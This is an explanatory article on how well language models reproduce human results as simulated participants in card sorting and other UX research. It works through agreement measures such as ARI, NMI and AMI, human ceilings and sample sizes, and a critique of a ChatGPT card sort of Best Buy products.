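# How well language models reproduce human results as simulated participants in card sorting, UX and behavioural research

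## Card sorting and simulated participants

Card sorting is a research method for learning how people group and name content, and designers use it mostly to plan menus. For example, a town council's web team might have 40 pages to arrange, from parking permits to school admissions. The team can put each page's title on a card and ask each of 30 residents to sort the cards into groups that seem sensible. It can also paste the titles into a language model, ask how 30 residents would group them, and get an answer in about a minute.

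In the second case, the model is a simulated participant, prompted to respond to a study as a human participant would. Some writers call this a "synthetic user" or "synthetic participant". Researchers have compared such responses with human ones in card sorts, other user experience (UX) studies and psychology experiments. Whether the two agree depends partly on the human result, which varies more than one might expect.

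### What people do with the cards

In an open card sort, people group the cards into categories that they create and name themselves. In a closed sort, the researcher sets the categories beforehand and people only place the cards in them. A hybrid sort supplies categories and lets people add their own. The Government of Ontario's *Card sorting* recommends open sorts for seeing how people categorise from their own experience, and closed sorts for testing an existing structure or fitting new items into it. Most work on simulated sorting concerns open sorts.

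The team hopes to learn the participants' mental model, which is how they expect the content to be arranged. Adepegba (2026), in *Card Sorting in the Age of AI*, gives the example of someone sorting cards for a healthcare site who put prescription refills under "things I do every month". A pharmacist would probably have put them under pharmacy services. Both groupings are logical, but only the first describes how that patient looks for a refill.

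Sorting is tiring, so researchers keep the sets small. Ontario advises using no more than 50 cards. Adepegba reports that when the British charity Barnardo's redesigned its website, the agency gave participants 40 of the 185 page labels. Sauro, in *10 Things to Know about Card Sorting*, passes on a rule of thumb of 30 minutes for 50 cards. People working alone online can be much quicker. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?*, recorded median times of about ten and a half minutes for 50 electrical goods and twelve and a half for 50 banking terms. All three work at UXtweak, whose platform runs card sorts and recruits participants, and their studies make up much of the evidence on simulated UX research. Paea, Katsanos and Bulivou (2022), in *Information Architecture*, found that sorting 41 cards took between 30 and 70 minutes face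 to face, with a researcher on hand to talk through the reasoning. Their 20 participants, staff and students at a university in the South Pacific, each made between four and eleven groups from the same cards.

### From many sorts to one set of groups

Thirty residents will produce thirty arrangements, with different numbers of groups and different group names. Researchers usually combine them by ignoring the names and calculating, for each pair of cards, the percentage of participants who put both in the same group. The table of these percentages is called a similarity matrix.

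Three of the council's cards and four invented residents are enough to build a small matrix by hand. Ana groups "Parking permits" and "Report a pothole" as "Roads" and puts "Bin collection" under "Home". Ben groups the pothole and bin cards as "Street problems" and leaves permits on their own. Chloe groups the cards as Ana did but calls her groups "Transport" and "Rubbish". Dev puts all three in one group, "My street". The matrix therefore shows that three residents paired permits with potholes, two paired potholes with bins, and only Dev paired permits with bins.

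| | Parking permits | Report a pothole | Bin collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | – | 75% | 25% |
| Report a pothole | 75% | – | 50% |
| Bin collection | 25% | 50% | – |

In general, the entry for cards *i* and *j* is the number of people who grouped *i* with *j*, divided by the number of people who saw both. The divisor matters when each person sorts only a random subset of a large card set. If Chloe had never seen the bin card, the entry for potholes and bins would rise from 50% (two of four residents) to 67% (two of three).

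The table leaves out some information. Ana's "Roads" and Chloe's "Transport" now count as the same opinion, as intended, but the table drops the names themselves, which might have made good menu labels. People who make a few big piles also have more influence on the table than people who make many small ones. Dev added to every pair, while Ana added to one.

The team then uses a clustering algorithm to form groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with every card by itself and joins the closest pair first, which here is permits and potholes at 75%. The bin card's links to these two cards are 25% and 50%, which average 37.5%. It stays separate if the team accepts only joins of 60% or more, but joins the other two if the threshold is 35%. Software draws the sequence of joins as a tree diagram called a dendrogram. Sauro calls reading groups from it "notoriously subjective", especially when participants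 disagree. The other common algorithm, k-means, treats cards as points in space and divides them into *k* groups so that each card is as close as possible to the centre of its own group. Analysts may first run multidimensional scaling, which turns the matrix into a map where cards that people often paired are close together.

Researchers have to choose *k*, the number of groups. Paea and colleagues tried five methods on their university data, including averaging the number of groups that participants had made. Four methods gave seven groups and one gave six.

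Human results also depend on the sample. When Kuric and colleagues resampled the 40 people who had sorted each full set of cards, a correlation of .90 between similarity matrices took five participants for the electrical goods, and .95 took eight. For the banking terms, which are more abstract and less familiar, it took 14 and 22. Sauro cites an older resampling study of 168 users by Tullis and Wood, in which samples of 20 to 30 gave correlations above .93 with the full result. The council's 30 residents would therefore be enough for most purposes, although a second 30 would not produce quite the same table. Any comparison with a model has to allow for this variation, and also needs a score for how far two groupings agree.

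### Tests that come after the sort

A menu that follows people's groupings is a sensible first draft, but a menu that departs from them is not always harder to use. For that reason, teams commonly follow a card sort with a tree test, as Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025) explain in *Card Sorting Simulator*. In a tree test, participants look for particular items in a text-only version of the site's structure, so visual design neither helps nor distracts them. The University of Glasgow's *UX Framework* suggests five to eight realistic tasks, such as finding the cost of next-day delivery.

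Once a team has page designs, it can run a first-click test, which asks participants where in a static image they would click to solve a task (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026, *What Would GPT Click*). In *Getting the first click right* (2019), the British tax office, HMRC, asked users of a redesigned homepage where they would go to find out why they had underpaid tax. Only 38% clicked the correct link. Users had expected the whole tile around the link to be clickable, so the designers made it clickable, and the figure rose to 57%. In a preference test, participants pick their favourite of two or more designs and usually say why. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had models do the same in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*.

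### One person, a group or a population

A language model can stand in for the participant in any of these studies. The prompt normally includes a persona, which describes the person or population the model should answer as. Gerosa, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2023) distinguish three levels in *Can AI Serve as a Substitute for Human Subjects in Software Engineering*.

A single-persona prompt describes one individual. Gerosa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the age, gender, location and occupation of an invented open source contributor, then interviewed it in that role. As "John", the model first talked about technical hurdles. When they changed the persona to a woman, "Mary", and kept the other characteristics, it first talked about community and learning, and mentioned leading the work on documentation. The researchers interpreted this as matching earlier findings on what motivates men and women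 in open source. But a model relying on gender stereotypes would produce the same two interviews, and one pair of transcripts cannot show which explanation is right.

With a multi-persona prompt, a model simulates a group. In one example, a single prompt describes five characters, including a project maintainer, a novice and a web designer worried about accessibility, and the model writes their whole discussion round by round.

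A mega-persona prompt describes a population and asks for its answers all at once. Gerosa and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was 242 open source contributors, gave the percentages for gender, age, experience, region and pay, and asked what share would choose each answer to a survey question. The model's figures differed from those of a real survey by an average of 4 percentage points over five questions, though for one answer it gave 20% where the real figure was 34%. The real survey was the researchers' own earlier work, and GPT-4's training data may have included it, a risk they raise for replications of established studies. They also describe a slower alternative, in which a researcher writes many individual personas in census proportions, prompts the model with each one separately and adds up the answers. When they wrote, it was not yet known which method was more accurate.

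The *Card Sorting Simulator* study simulates card sorts at the population level. Its prompts ask the model to imagine that it represents a given number of participants, and supply the sample's demographics, the welcome message and instructions that the real participants had read, and the list of cards. Kuric and colleagues varied what the model had to return: raw data listing every imagined participant's groups, a finished similarity matrix, or the single grouping that best fitted the whole sample. The last two are cases of aggregate prompting, which means asking a model once for the result a whole sample would produce. When a model writes 75% into such a matrix, it is estimating the figure without any individual sorts to count.

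The raw data contains individual sorts, but they are not independent, because the model generates the twelfth participant with the first eleven already in its context. Separate prompts remove that link but require a call for each participant, and all the answers still come from one model. Longer outputs also had more missing answers and formatting errors in Kuric and colleagues' simulated preference tests, so they had population personas answer in batches of 20.

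### What a persona can contain

Personas range from a few words to a file on a real person. In *What Are the Different Types of Synthetic Users?*, an article for the research firm MeasuringU, Lewis and Sauro sort them into five types by how much human data each is based on.

The least detailed of the five types is the AI proto persona, a one-line role such as "You are a resident of this town". A demographic-based persona adds age, gender, occupation or region. A persona-based prompt describes a character in a paragraph, such as Lewis and Sauro's example of a 27-year-old graphic designer who always has a sketchbook at hand. None of these three has to include anything the council has learned about its own residents. A research-grounded persona does, because its prompt draws on interviews, survey results, web analytics or customer-support logs that a public model would not normally have seen.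 A digital twin uses rich data on one real person to try to reproduce that person's answers. Lewis and Sauro consider it the best grounded of the five, but regard its accuracy in real use as an open research question.

They also warn that demographics are often only weakly related to the topics of UX research. This is a serious limit for card sorting, because knowing that a resident is 52 and works in a bank tells you little about whether she would look for bin collection under "Home" or "Street problems".

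Real studies often mix the types. Lewis and Sauro discuss a 2024 survey simulation by Bisbee and colleagues that gave the model each real respondent's age, income, education, ideology and party, but no interview transcript or voting history. For their preference tests, Kuric and colleagues summarised whatever the original study had recorded about its audience, including experience and habits. If a study had no specific target audience, they used the general population's distribution of age, gender, education and personality.

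### Why teams ask a model, and what a fluent answer proves

At twelve minutes each, 30 residents would spend about six hours in total sorting the council's cards. Finding them is the larger expense. Recruitment is among the most costly parts of UX research, according to the *Card Sorting Simulator* study, and a team that rewords its cards after the first round may have to recruit again. A researcher who tried *UXAgent* (2025), which simulates usability tests with language-model agents, said that even five or ten people for a pilot study are hard to find. Lewis and Sauro add that people recruited online may not be who they say they are or may click through without reading.

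Gerosa and colleagues point to underrepresented groups, which are especially difficult to recruit, and to situations where involving people would be unsafe or unethical. Simulated participants are most needed in these cases, but there is less reason to trust them, because Gerosa and colleagues also cite work in which models failed to represent the views of some subpopulations. Adepegba reports that some teams have already replaced participants altogether, which he and many researchers oppose.

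The temptation is understandable because a model nearly always returns something plausible. Kuric and colleagues cite experiments in which readers struggled to tell model-written accounts of user experiences from human ones. But such a test checks one answer at a time, and a study depends on the mix of answers across a sample. Suppose a model simulated the four residents and gave Ana's sort four times. Each answer would be believable, and two of the residents, Ana and Chloe, did sort the cards that way. But the matrix would show 100% for permits and potholes and 0% for the other two pairs, where the residents produced 75%, 50% and 25%. Ben's idea of a "Street problems" page would be missing, and the team couldn't tell that from the model's output.

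Richer prompting can make this harder to spot. In their first-click tests, Kuric and colleagues found that personas made the simulated answers more believable but not meaningfully more accurate. Part of the difficulty is that a resident sorts cards with the memory of once looking for the bin calendar, while a model draws on text written mostly for other purposes and about other towns.

The gap can also change a study's conclusions. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), researchers evaluated methods for inferring a person's writing preferences with GPT-4o acting as the user, then repeated the experiment with people and got very different results. GPT-4o's own biases affected the evaluation, and people did things the simulation did not capture, such as settling for text that was merely good enough. The researchers suspect that their set-up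 widened the gap, so its size may differ in other tasks.

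## Measuring agreement between two groupings

Suppose a bank wants to arrange eight pages on its website. Customers sort cards representing the pages, and clustering turns their sorts into three groups. A language model predicts how the same customers would group the cards and also produces three groups.

| Customers | Model |
|---|---|
| Lost card, Report fraud, Contact support | Lost card, Card PIN, Card limits, Card travel insurance |
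| Card PIN, Card limits | Report fraud, Contact support |
| Card travel insurance, Home insurance, Claims | Home insurance, Claims |

The model put every page with "card" in its title into one group. The customers put the lost card page with the other emergencies and the card travel insurance page with the other insurance. With eight pages, a designer can easily see this difference, but researchers who compare dozens of studies need a score. Several scores exist, and they range from 0.18 to 0.68 for this pair of groupings, where 1 means identical.

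### Counting pairs of cards

Eight cards make 28 pairs. For each pair, researchers can check whether the customers put the two cards together and whether the model did.

| | Model: together | Model: apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers: together | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Customers: apart | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Total | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The three pairs that both put together are fraud with support, PIN with limits, and home insurance with claims. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree, whether by joining the cards or by separating them:

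Rand index = (3 + 16) / 28 = 0.68

This score overstates how well the two groupings match, because 16 of the 19 agreements are pairs that both the model and the customers kept apart, and any sort into several small groups keeps most pairs apart. If the model had left every card in its own group, the sort would be useless, but the Rand index would rise to 0.75 because the model would agree with the customers on all 21 pairs that they separated.

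The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes the agreement that would arise by chance. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) gives the general recipe, which Hubert and Arabie applied to the Rand index in 1985:

adjusted score = (actual − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the cards were dealt at random into groups of the same sizes as in the two sorts. The ARI measures agreement by counting the pairs of cards that both groupings join, which is 3 here. The customers joined 7 of the 28 pairs, or a quarter, so if the model's 8 joined pairs fell at random, we would expect 2 of them to match. The ARI uses the average of 7 and 8, or 7.5, as the maximum number of matching pairs.

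ARI = (3 − 2) / (7.5 − 2) = 0.18

So the model matched one more pair than a random deal would on average. The sort that puts every card in its own group has no pairs to match, and neither does a random deal of it, so its ARI is 0.

With so few cards, moving one can change the ARI a lot. Moving only "Lost card" from the model's card group to the group with fraud and support would raise the ARI from 0.18 to 0.62. The change is this large because each card in a group of four belongs to three pairs, and all three of this card's pairs were wrong.

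### Measuring shared information

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a card's group in one sort reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a sort is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over its groups, where *p* is each group's share of the cards.

The customers' groups hold three, two and three of the eight cards, so your uncertainty about the customers' group for a card picked at random is 1.56 bits. The mutual information is how much this uncertainty falls, on average, when you learn the model's group for that card. If the model's group is the fraud group or the home insurance group, you know the customers' group for certain. If it is the big card group, which happens half the time, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain, because its four cards split one,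 two and one among the customers' groups. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 bits, and the mutual information is 1.56 − 0.75 = 0.81 bits.

The common version of NMI divides the mutual information by the average entropy of the two sorts, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The model's groups of four, two and two have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the average is 1.53 bits.

NMI = 0.81 / 1.53 = 0.53

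NMI scores a useless sort, one that puts every card in its own group, higher than the model's. Once you know a card's group in that sort, you know which card it is and therefore where the customers put it, so the mutual information is the full 1.56 bits. The sort's high entropy of 3 bits lowers its score by raising the average entropy to 2.28 bits, but the NMI is still 1.56 / 2.28 = 0.68.

The same thing happens in milder form whenever a model makes many small groups. Knowing that a card is in a small group narrows down which card it is, so small groups give more information about any other grouping, even a meaningless one. *FastAMI* (2023) describes this as a bias towards more granular groupings. The bias is worse with small card sets. Kuric and colleagues calculated NMI with the software library scikit-learn, whose *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* warns that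 random groupings can score well above zero when there are few items. Randomly sorting the bank's eight cards into groups of the same sizes as the model's would give an average NMI of 0.35.

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, studied how to correct such measures for chance. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance in the same way as the ARI. Dealing the bank's cards at random produces 0.54 bits of mutual information on average.

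AMI = (0.81 − 0.54) / (1.53 − 0.54) = 0.27

For the sort that puts every card in its own group, a random deal always gives the full 1.56 bits of mutual information, so the numerator and the AMI are both zero.

| Measure | Model's grouping | Every card alone | Identical groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1 |
| ARI | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| NMI | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1 |
| AMI | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |

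AMI also has critics. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) argues that the random groupings AMI uses mostly don't resemble the comparisons people make in practice. It proposes a different correction, although the two gave fairly similar results. *FastAMI* warns that AMI still favours sorts with more groups when researchers score many sorts against one fixed reference, as they usually do with simulations. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) called it an open problem when to prefer AMI and when to prefer the ARI.

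Still, the ARI and AMI are both safer than plain NMI. In their study of simulated card sorts, Kuric and colleagues chose NMI as the main measure because it can compare groupings with different numbers of groups, and they reported the ARI beside it. For an experiment with only human participants, they used AMI instead to avoid NMI's bias. Readers of the simulation results should therefore look at the ARI first, especially where a model made more groups than people did.

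### Moving cards and matching categories

Edit distance is the easiest score to explain to a design team. It is the smallest number of cards you would have to move to turn one grouping into the other, including moves into new, empty groups. The model's bank grouping needs two moves, "Lost card" to the fraud group and "Card travel insurance" to the home insurance group. To calculate the distance, you pair each group in one sort with at most one group in the other so that the pairs share as many cards as possible in total, then subtract the number of shared cards from the total number of cards. Here the three pairs share two cards each, so the distance is 8 − 6 = 2. The sort with every card alone is five moves away.

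An edit distance of two moves sounds much better than an ARI of 0.18, although both describe the same disagreement. Edit distance counts each misplaced card once, whereas the ARI counts every pair of cards that is grouped differently as a result. Edit distance also has no correction for chance, and it grows with the number of cards, so averages over studies of different sizes are hard to interpret. Dividing by the number of cards helps with the difference in size, so two moves among eight cards becomes 25%.

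People's sorts can differ a lot by this measure. Nawaz (2012), in *A Comparison of Card-sorting Analysis Methods*, asked students at a Malaysian university to sort 37 products from an auction site, and analysed 25 of the sorts. On average, 14 of the 37 cards had to be moved to turn one student's sort into another's.

Cohen's kappa was designed for studies in which two people assign items to the same fixed categories, and it corrects their agreement for chance. It suits closed card sorts, but in an open sort an analyst first has to match the model's categories to the customers'. For the bank, the best matching puts six of the eight cards in corresponding categories, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The customers' categories hold three, two and three cards, and the model's matching ones hold two, four and two. Two random placements with those category sizes would agree on a card with a probability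 of (3×2 + 2×4 + 3×2) / 64 = 0.31.

kappa = (0.75 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.64

This is far above the ARI, partly because the analyst picks the matching that makes agreement highest, so even random groupings would tend to score above zero. But the two measures are closely related. If you treat the 28 pairs as the items, and "together" and "apart" as the categories, kappa for the bank example is 0.18, exactly the ARI. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) reports a proof that pair-counting scores in general, once corrected for chance, become one of the standard measures of agreement between raters.

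Matching also becomes arbitrary when one grouping splits a category that the other keeps whole. If customers have one "Insurance" group and the model has separate groups for travel and home insurance, someone must choose one of the model's groups as the match and count the other as wrong. Kuric and colleagues make this objection to an earlier comparison of ChatGPT with shoppers, which assumed that the two sets of categories would match one to one.

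### Comparing similarity matrices

A similarity matrix contains more information than a finished grouping, so researchers also compare matrices directly. They take the percentage for each pair of cards from both matrices and calculate the correlation, which is high if people and the model often grouped the same pairs.

A test of whether such a correlation could be due to chance must account for the fact that the entries are not independent. If several people put "Card PIN" somewhere odd, every pair that includes that card changes. *Cross-study Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method* (Katsanos, Avouris and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the Mantel test, which shuffles the card names on one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation. The study repeated this 10,000 times. If almost none of the shuffled matrices correlate as strongly as the real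 one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A significant result shows only that the two matrices have something in common, which will be true of nearly any sensible sort of the same cards. The size of the correlation is more informative, but it depends on how you calculate it. For two groups of people sorting the same travel-site cards, Katsanos and colleagues got .42 with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the pairs, and .61 from the Mantel test. The figures probably differ because the Mantel test ordinarily uses Pearson's correlation, which works on the percentages themselves. In their human-only experiment, Kuric and colleagues ran the Mantel test with Spearman's correlation, so their figures are not directly comparable with the .61.

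Another difficulty arises when a model returns one grouping for the whole sample, because a grouping contains no percentages. Kuric and colleagues built matrices from such groupings by giving each pair of cards 100% if the model put them together and 0% if it did not. They acknowledge that these matrices are "inherently sparse".

In the council's three-card example, the residents' matrix held 75%, 50% and 25%, and a 60% threshold joined only permits and potholes. Turned back into a matrix, that grouping holds 100%, 0% and 0%. Its Pearson correlation with the residents' matrix is .87, so even the right grouping cannot score 1. Half the residents put potholes and bins together, but the pair now has the same 0% as two cards that nobody would join. The matrix no longer shows which cards people disagree about, and those are often the cards a designer most needs to know about.

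### The human ceiling

Two samples of people will not produce quite the same matrix, so a simulation's score means little unless it is compared with the agreement between those samples, which is called the human ceiling.

A model's agreement with people is easier to judge next to how well people agree with each other, as research on another task shows. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and models completed 846 analogies, and the researchers compared the average meaning of their answers on a scale where 1 means identical. The best model scored .825 against people. The researchers also split the human answers into random halves, 1,000 times for each analogy, and compared one half with the other. The halves scored .898, so the model fell short by about .07, and its answers were reliably different from people's. Some answers that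 only models gave were rated higher than the human ones, but that doesn't help a simulation, which aims to predict what people would do.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar split to set an upper bound for matrices of how similar people and models find sentences. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split human survey answers in half 2,000 times and recorded the distance between the halves each time. A good simulation should fall within the resulting range, which is more useful than a single figure because two human samples can be unusually close or far apart by chance.

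The same approach works for card sorts. Bussolon (2009), in *Card Sorting, Category Validity, and Contextual Navigation*, describes dividing participants at random into two equal groups, making a matrix for each and correlating the two. He also correlates each card's row in the first matrix with its row in the second, which helps to find the cards that people place inconsistently.

Halving a sample makes each half noisier, so this split-half ceiling is somewhat low for the full sample. A good model can even score above it, and one that captured the average participant perfectly would, because researchers normally compare a model with the average of all the participants, which is steadier than the average of either half.

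### How many people make a stable result

Tullis and Wood's study of 168 people is the best-known evidence on sample size in card sorting. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen reported in a 2004 column that matrices from smaller samples correlated with the full one at .90 with 15 people, .95 with 30 and .98 with 60. These correlations do not measure a ceiling, although they can look as if they do. *Merging Methodologies* (Thomas and Johnson, 2013) quotes Tullis and Wood's conclusion that paying for more than 20 to 30 participants may not be cost-effective. *Card Sorting: Current Practices and Beyond* (Wood and Wood, 2008) sets the condition that the 25 to 30 participants represent the real users and know the subject.

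Every sub-sample was part of the full sample. Thirty people drawn from 168 contribute nearly a fifth of the matrix they are compared with, so some of the .95 is their agreement with themselves. The study shows when adding more people from the same pool stops changing the result, which is what a team planning a card sort wants to know, but it doesn't show how well 30 people would match 30 others.

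Kuric and colleagues' 2025 experiment allows both comparisons on the same data. It had 160 participants in the UK, with 40 sorting each of four versions: 50 electrical goods, 50 banking terms, or a random 30 cards from either set. The researchers resampled each group of 40 and also compared pairs of smaller groups within it, of about 13 people each. Some of these smaller groups were made up of high or low scorers on personality tests, and others were formed at random as a baseline. The random groups are the useful ones here because they give a human ceiling for small samples.

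| Cards each person sorted | People needed to reach .90 with their own group of 40 | Correlation between two random groups of about 13 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 electrical goods | 5 | .91 |
| 30 of 50 electrical goods | 15 | .69 |
| All 50 banking terms | 14 | .68 |
| 30 of 50 banking terms | 25 | .35 |

For the full set of banking terms, 14 people reproduced their own group's matrix at .90, while two separate groups of 13 agreed at .68. Much of that gap arises because the 14 people were also part of the group they were compared with, and some of the rest because that group was larger than 13. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with more data, puts agreement between groups of 40 at roughly .87 for the banking terms and about .97 for the electrical goods.

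The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the cards. A model whose matrix correlated .65 with that of 13 people would do about as well as 13 other people on the banking terms, but badly on the electrical goods.

Showing each person fewer cards lowers the ceiling on agreement further. If each person sorts 30 of 50 cards, only about a third of participants see any given pair, so 40 people provide around 14 judgements per pair and a group of 13 provides fewer than five. The matrices from full sets and subsets correlated at .93 for the electrical goods and .78 for the banking terms, and the AMIs between the final groupings were .71 and .49. Different people sorted the full sets and the subsets, so ordinary differences between samples would explain part of the disagreement.

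For teams that use subsets, Kuric and colleagues suggest a formula for the number of participants needed to get a stable result, *N* = 15 − 90 × log₁₀(share of cards shown). It gives 15 people for the full set and 35 when each person sees 60% of the cards. They fitted it only to those two shares, so it is a guess for other shares. They estimate that a team would need 82 people for its subset results to match the full-set banking result at .90.

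Katsanos and colleagues ran six separate open sorts with 140 participants, all technology students or practitioners. Three groups sorted 38 items for a travel site and three others sorted 55 items for an online shop. The correlations between groups from the Mantel test ranged from .61 to .93. The gender mix varied a lot between groups but does not seem to explain the range, since one of the two shop groups that agreed best, at .93, was mostly women and the other mostly men. The researchers conclude that a practitioner can usually run one study instead of several. That is reasonable for the shop, but two travel studies that correlate at .61 would probably not lead to the same menu.

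Final groupings are less stable than the matrices behind them. When Katsanos and colleagues cut each tree diagram into a menu, the menus agreed on between 63% and 93% of items. In Kuric and colleagues' full banking set, it took 22 people to reach a matrix correlation of .95, but 35 to reach an AMI of .8 between the final groupings. The method of analysis also affects the result. Nawaz merged the same 25 students' sorts in two standard ways, both with a 60% threshold, and got five groups from one and nine from the other. A model that returned nine groups would look accurate or far too fine-grained, depending on which method the researchers had used.

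### What the scores leave out

None of these measures uses the names of the groups. Two sorts that put the same pages together count as identical under the ARI, even if people called a group "Emergencies" and the model called it "Account security services". Two groups of people can also produce similar matrices but different names. For the electrical goods, the matrices from the full set and the subsets correlated .93. But people who saw 30 cards used the words "small" and "large" eight times each in their group names, and people who saw all 50 never used them. When Kuric and colleagues merged names with the same theme, such as "phones" and "Telephony", they counted 39 themes for the full set and 59 for the subsets. A team that wants menu labels from a simulation has to compare the names separately, by reading them or by counting shared words and themes.

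Agreement scores also don't show the reasons for a grouping. In Nawaz's example, people might group a monkey with a banana because monkeys eat bananas, or with a panda because both are mammals. These groupings differ, so a score would at least reflect that. But one bank customer might put "Lost card" with "Report fraud" because both are urgent, and another because both mean phoning the bank. Their groupings would match on these cards but could differ if the bank added "Change my address", which also means a phone call but is not urgent. A model can match people's grouping without having any such reason, and the score would be the same.

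The scores that compare finished groupings ignore how much people differ, and the matrix keeps only part of that information. Nawaz gives an example with three people sorting three cards. In one case, one person groups all three cards together and the other two keep them all apart. In the other, each person groups a different pair. In both cases, each pair of cards is grouped together by one person out of three, so the matrices are identical even though the people sorted the cards differently.

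A high ceiling can also hide disagreement between people. Bussolon imagines 100 people, half of whom put a certain card in one category and half in another. If they are split into two random groups, each group will also divide about evenly, so the two matrices will agree very well on a card that people strongly disagree about. For example, half of a bank's customers might expect its travel insurance page under cards and half under insurance. Clustering has to put the page in one category, and a model that chose the same one would get a perfect score even though half the customers would look in the other menu first.

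## ChatGPT sorts 40 Best Buy products

The first published comparison between a language model's card sort and a human one appeared at the start of 2024. Jeff Sauro, Will Schiavone and Jim Lewis of MeasuringU had data from 200 people who had sorted 40 products from the website of Best Buy, an American electronics chain. They asked ChatGPT-4 to group the names of the same 40 products into categories. When Kuric and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, before their own much larger test, they knew of no other such comparison.

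The Best Buy study followed a 2023 experiment in which MeasuringU had three people and three runs of ChatGPT-4 sort the same user comments into themes. At the time, MeasuringU noted, enthusiasts were suggesting that GPT-4 could do the work of UX researchers, including creating personas for usability tests. According to the firm's review of 2023, the model agreed with the human coders only slightly less than the coders agreed with each other. Sorting product cards was a natural next step because it also involves putting short texts into groups.

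### What ChatGPT returned

ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the card sort three times, with slightly different prompts. Nielsen (2024) reported in his newsletter, *UX Roundup*, that ChatGPT and the human data both led to five categories with very similar names, and that between 63% and 77% of the products were in the same category in both.

Kuric and colleagues report an average match of 68%. The lowest of the three runs scored 63% and the highest 77%, so the other must have scored about 64%. If the percentages are shares of the 40 products, ChatGPT on average put about 27 products where the human structure had them, and the best run matched five or six more than the worst. The prompt wording also changed between runs, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from the wording and how much from chance.

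The researchers also calculated kappa, which corrects the match rate for chance. Sauro and Lewis, in *Assistant, Analyst, and User*, a later overview of the firm's work on AI, describe it as "moderate to substantial". Analysts usually apply those labels to values of about .4 to .6 and .6 to .8. If each of the five categories held about eight products, random placement would match a fifth of them, and match rates of 63% and 77% would give kappas of about .54 and .71, which fit that description. Sauro and Lewis add that none of ChatGPT's placements was obviously bad.

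### The human side of the comparison

ChatGPT's five categories were compared with five that human researchers had "synthesized", in Sauro and Lewis's word, from the results of a standard open card sort with the participants. In its next article on ChatGPT, MeasuringU explained that the outcome of any card sort ultimately depends on the judgement of the researcher who assembles the structure.

The comparison used one finished structure for the human results, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT would reproduce the differences between the 200 participants, who certainly did not all make the same five groups. The similarity of the names is also less impressive because researchers had settled on the human names. ChatGPT's wording therefore resembled that of UX professionals summarising shoppers, which may differ from the words the shoppers typed.

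According to Nielsen, the prompts asked ChatGPT to group the products, so it wasn't playing a shopper. Sauro and Lewis also say that their firm has not yet run studies with individually crafted synthetic users. The nearest human equivalent to ChatGPT's role here is a designer who drafts a menu from a product list without doing any research. The experiment therefore tested whether a model's draft would resemble what a team would build after hearing from 200 people. That is useful to know when planning a website, but it is different from simulating participants.

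### Is a 68% match good?

Nielsen called the overlap very high, but ChatGPT's three runs would fall in the lower half of the range found with people. Katsanos and colleagues made menus from separate groups' card sorts, and the menus agreed on 63% to 93% of items. However, people agree about some subjects much more than others.

People tend to agree on how to sort electrical goods, since even small random groups produced very similar matrices in the human-only experiment by Kuric and colleagues. The Best Buy structure came from 200 people sorting similar products, so another 200 would probably have produced much the same structure. Sampling noise is therefore a poor explanation for the 13 or so products that ChatGPT placed elsewhere. The researchers' choice of analysis method may explain some of them, because two sound methods can produce different groups from the same sorts. A second team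 analysing the same 200 sorts would have shown how many products this affected.

The match rate also depends on the one-to-one pairing of categories that Kuric and colleagues criticise. This pairing can hide two very different kinds of disagreement, even though it looks natural when both sides have five categories. In an invented example, people sort 40 products into five groups of eight: televisions and audio, computers, phones, large appliances and small appliances.

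Model A splits televisions and audio into separate groups of four products each and puts computers and phones together, so it has five groups, as the people do. When each of its groups is paired with one human group, the four audio products and the eight phones have no match, so 28 of 40 products count as correct. Model B keeps the same five groups as the people but puts 12 products in the wrong ones, such as a toaster with the phones and a laptop with the fridges. No two of these products move from the same human group to the same wrong group.

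| | Products matched | Kappa | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: splits one group and merges two | 70% | .63 | .69 |
| Model B: misplaces 12 products one by one | 70% | .63 | .35 |

Model A's menu would work, and a designer could make it match the human one by splitting one category and merging two others. Model B's menu has a dozen faults. The match rate and kappa are the same for both models, but the ARI, which does not require pairing categories, differs clearly. Sauro and Lewis said there were no obviously bad placements, which suggests that ChatGPT was nothing like Model B. But that is their impression from reading the groups, and the percentages alone would not have ruled out a result like Model B's.

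### One set of familiar products

Kuric and colleagues also criticise the study for using only one set of cards. The three runs show how much ChatGPT varied on these products, but not how it would do on a bank's services or a council's web pages.

The products were probably an easy case as well. MeasuringU called the Best Buy items "concrete and arguably easier to categorize" for both people and ChatGPT, and deliberately chose the more abstract website of the US tax authority for its next experiment, a tree test. Most adults have used a washing machine and know what it does, but "Amend return" requires some knowledge of the tax system, and people who lack it will guess in different ways.

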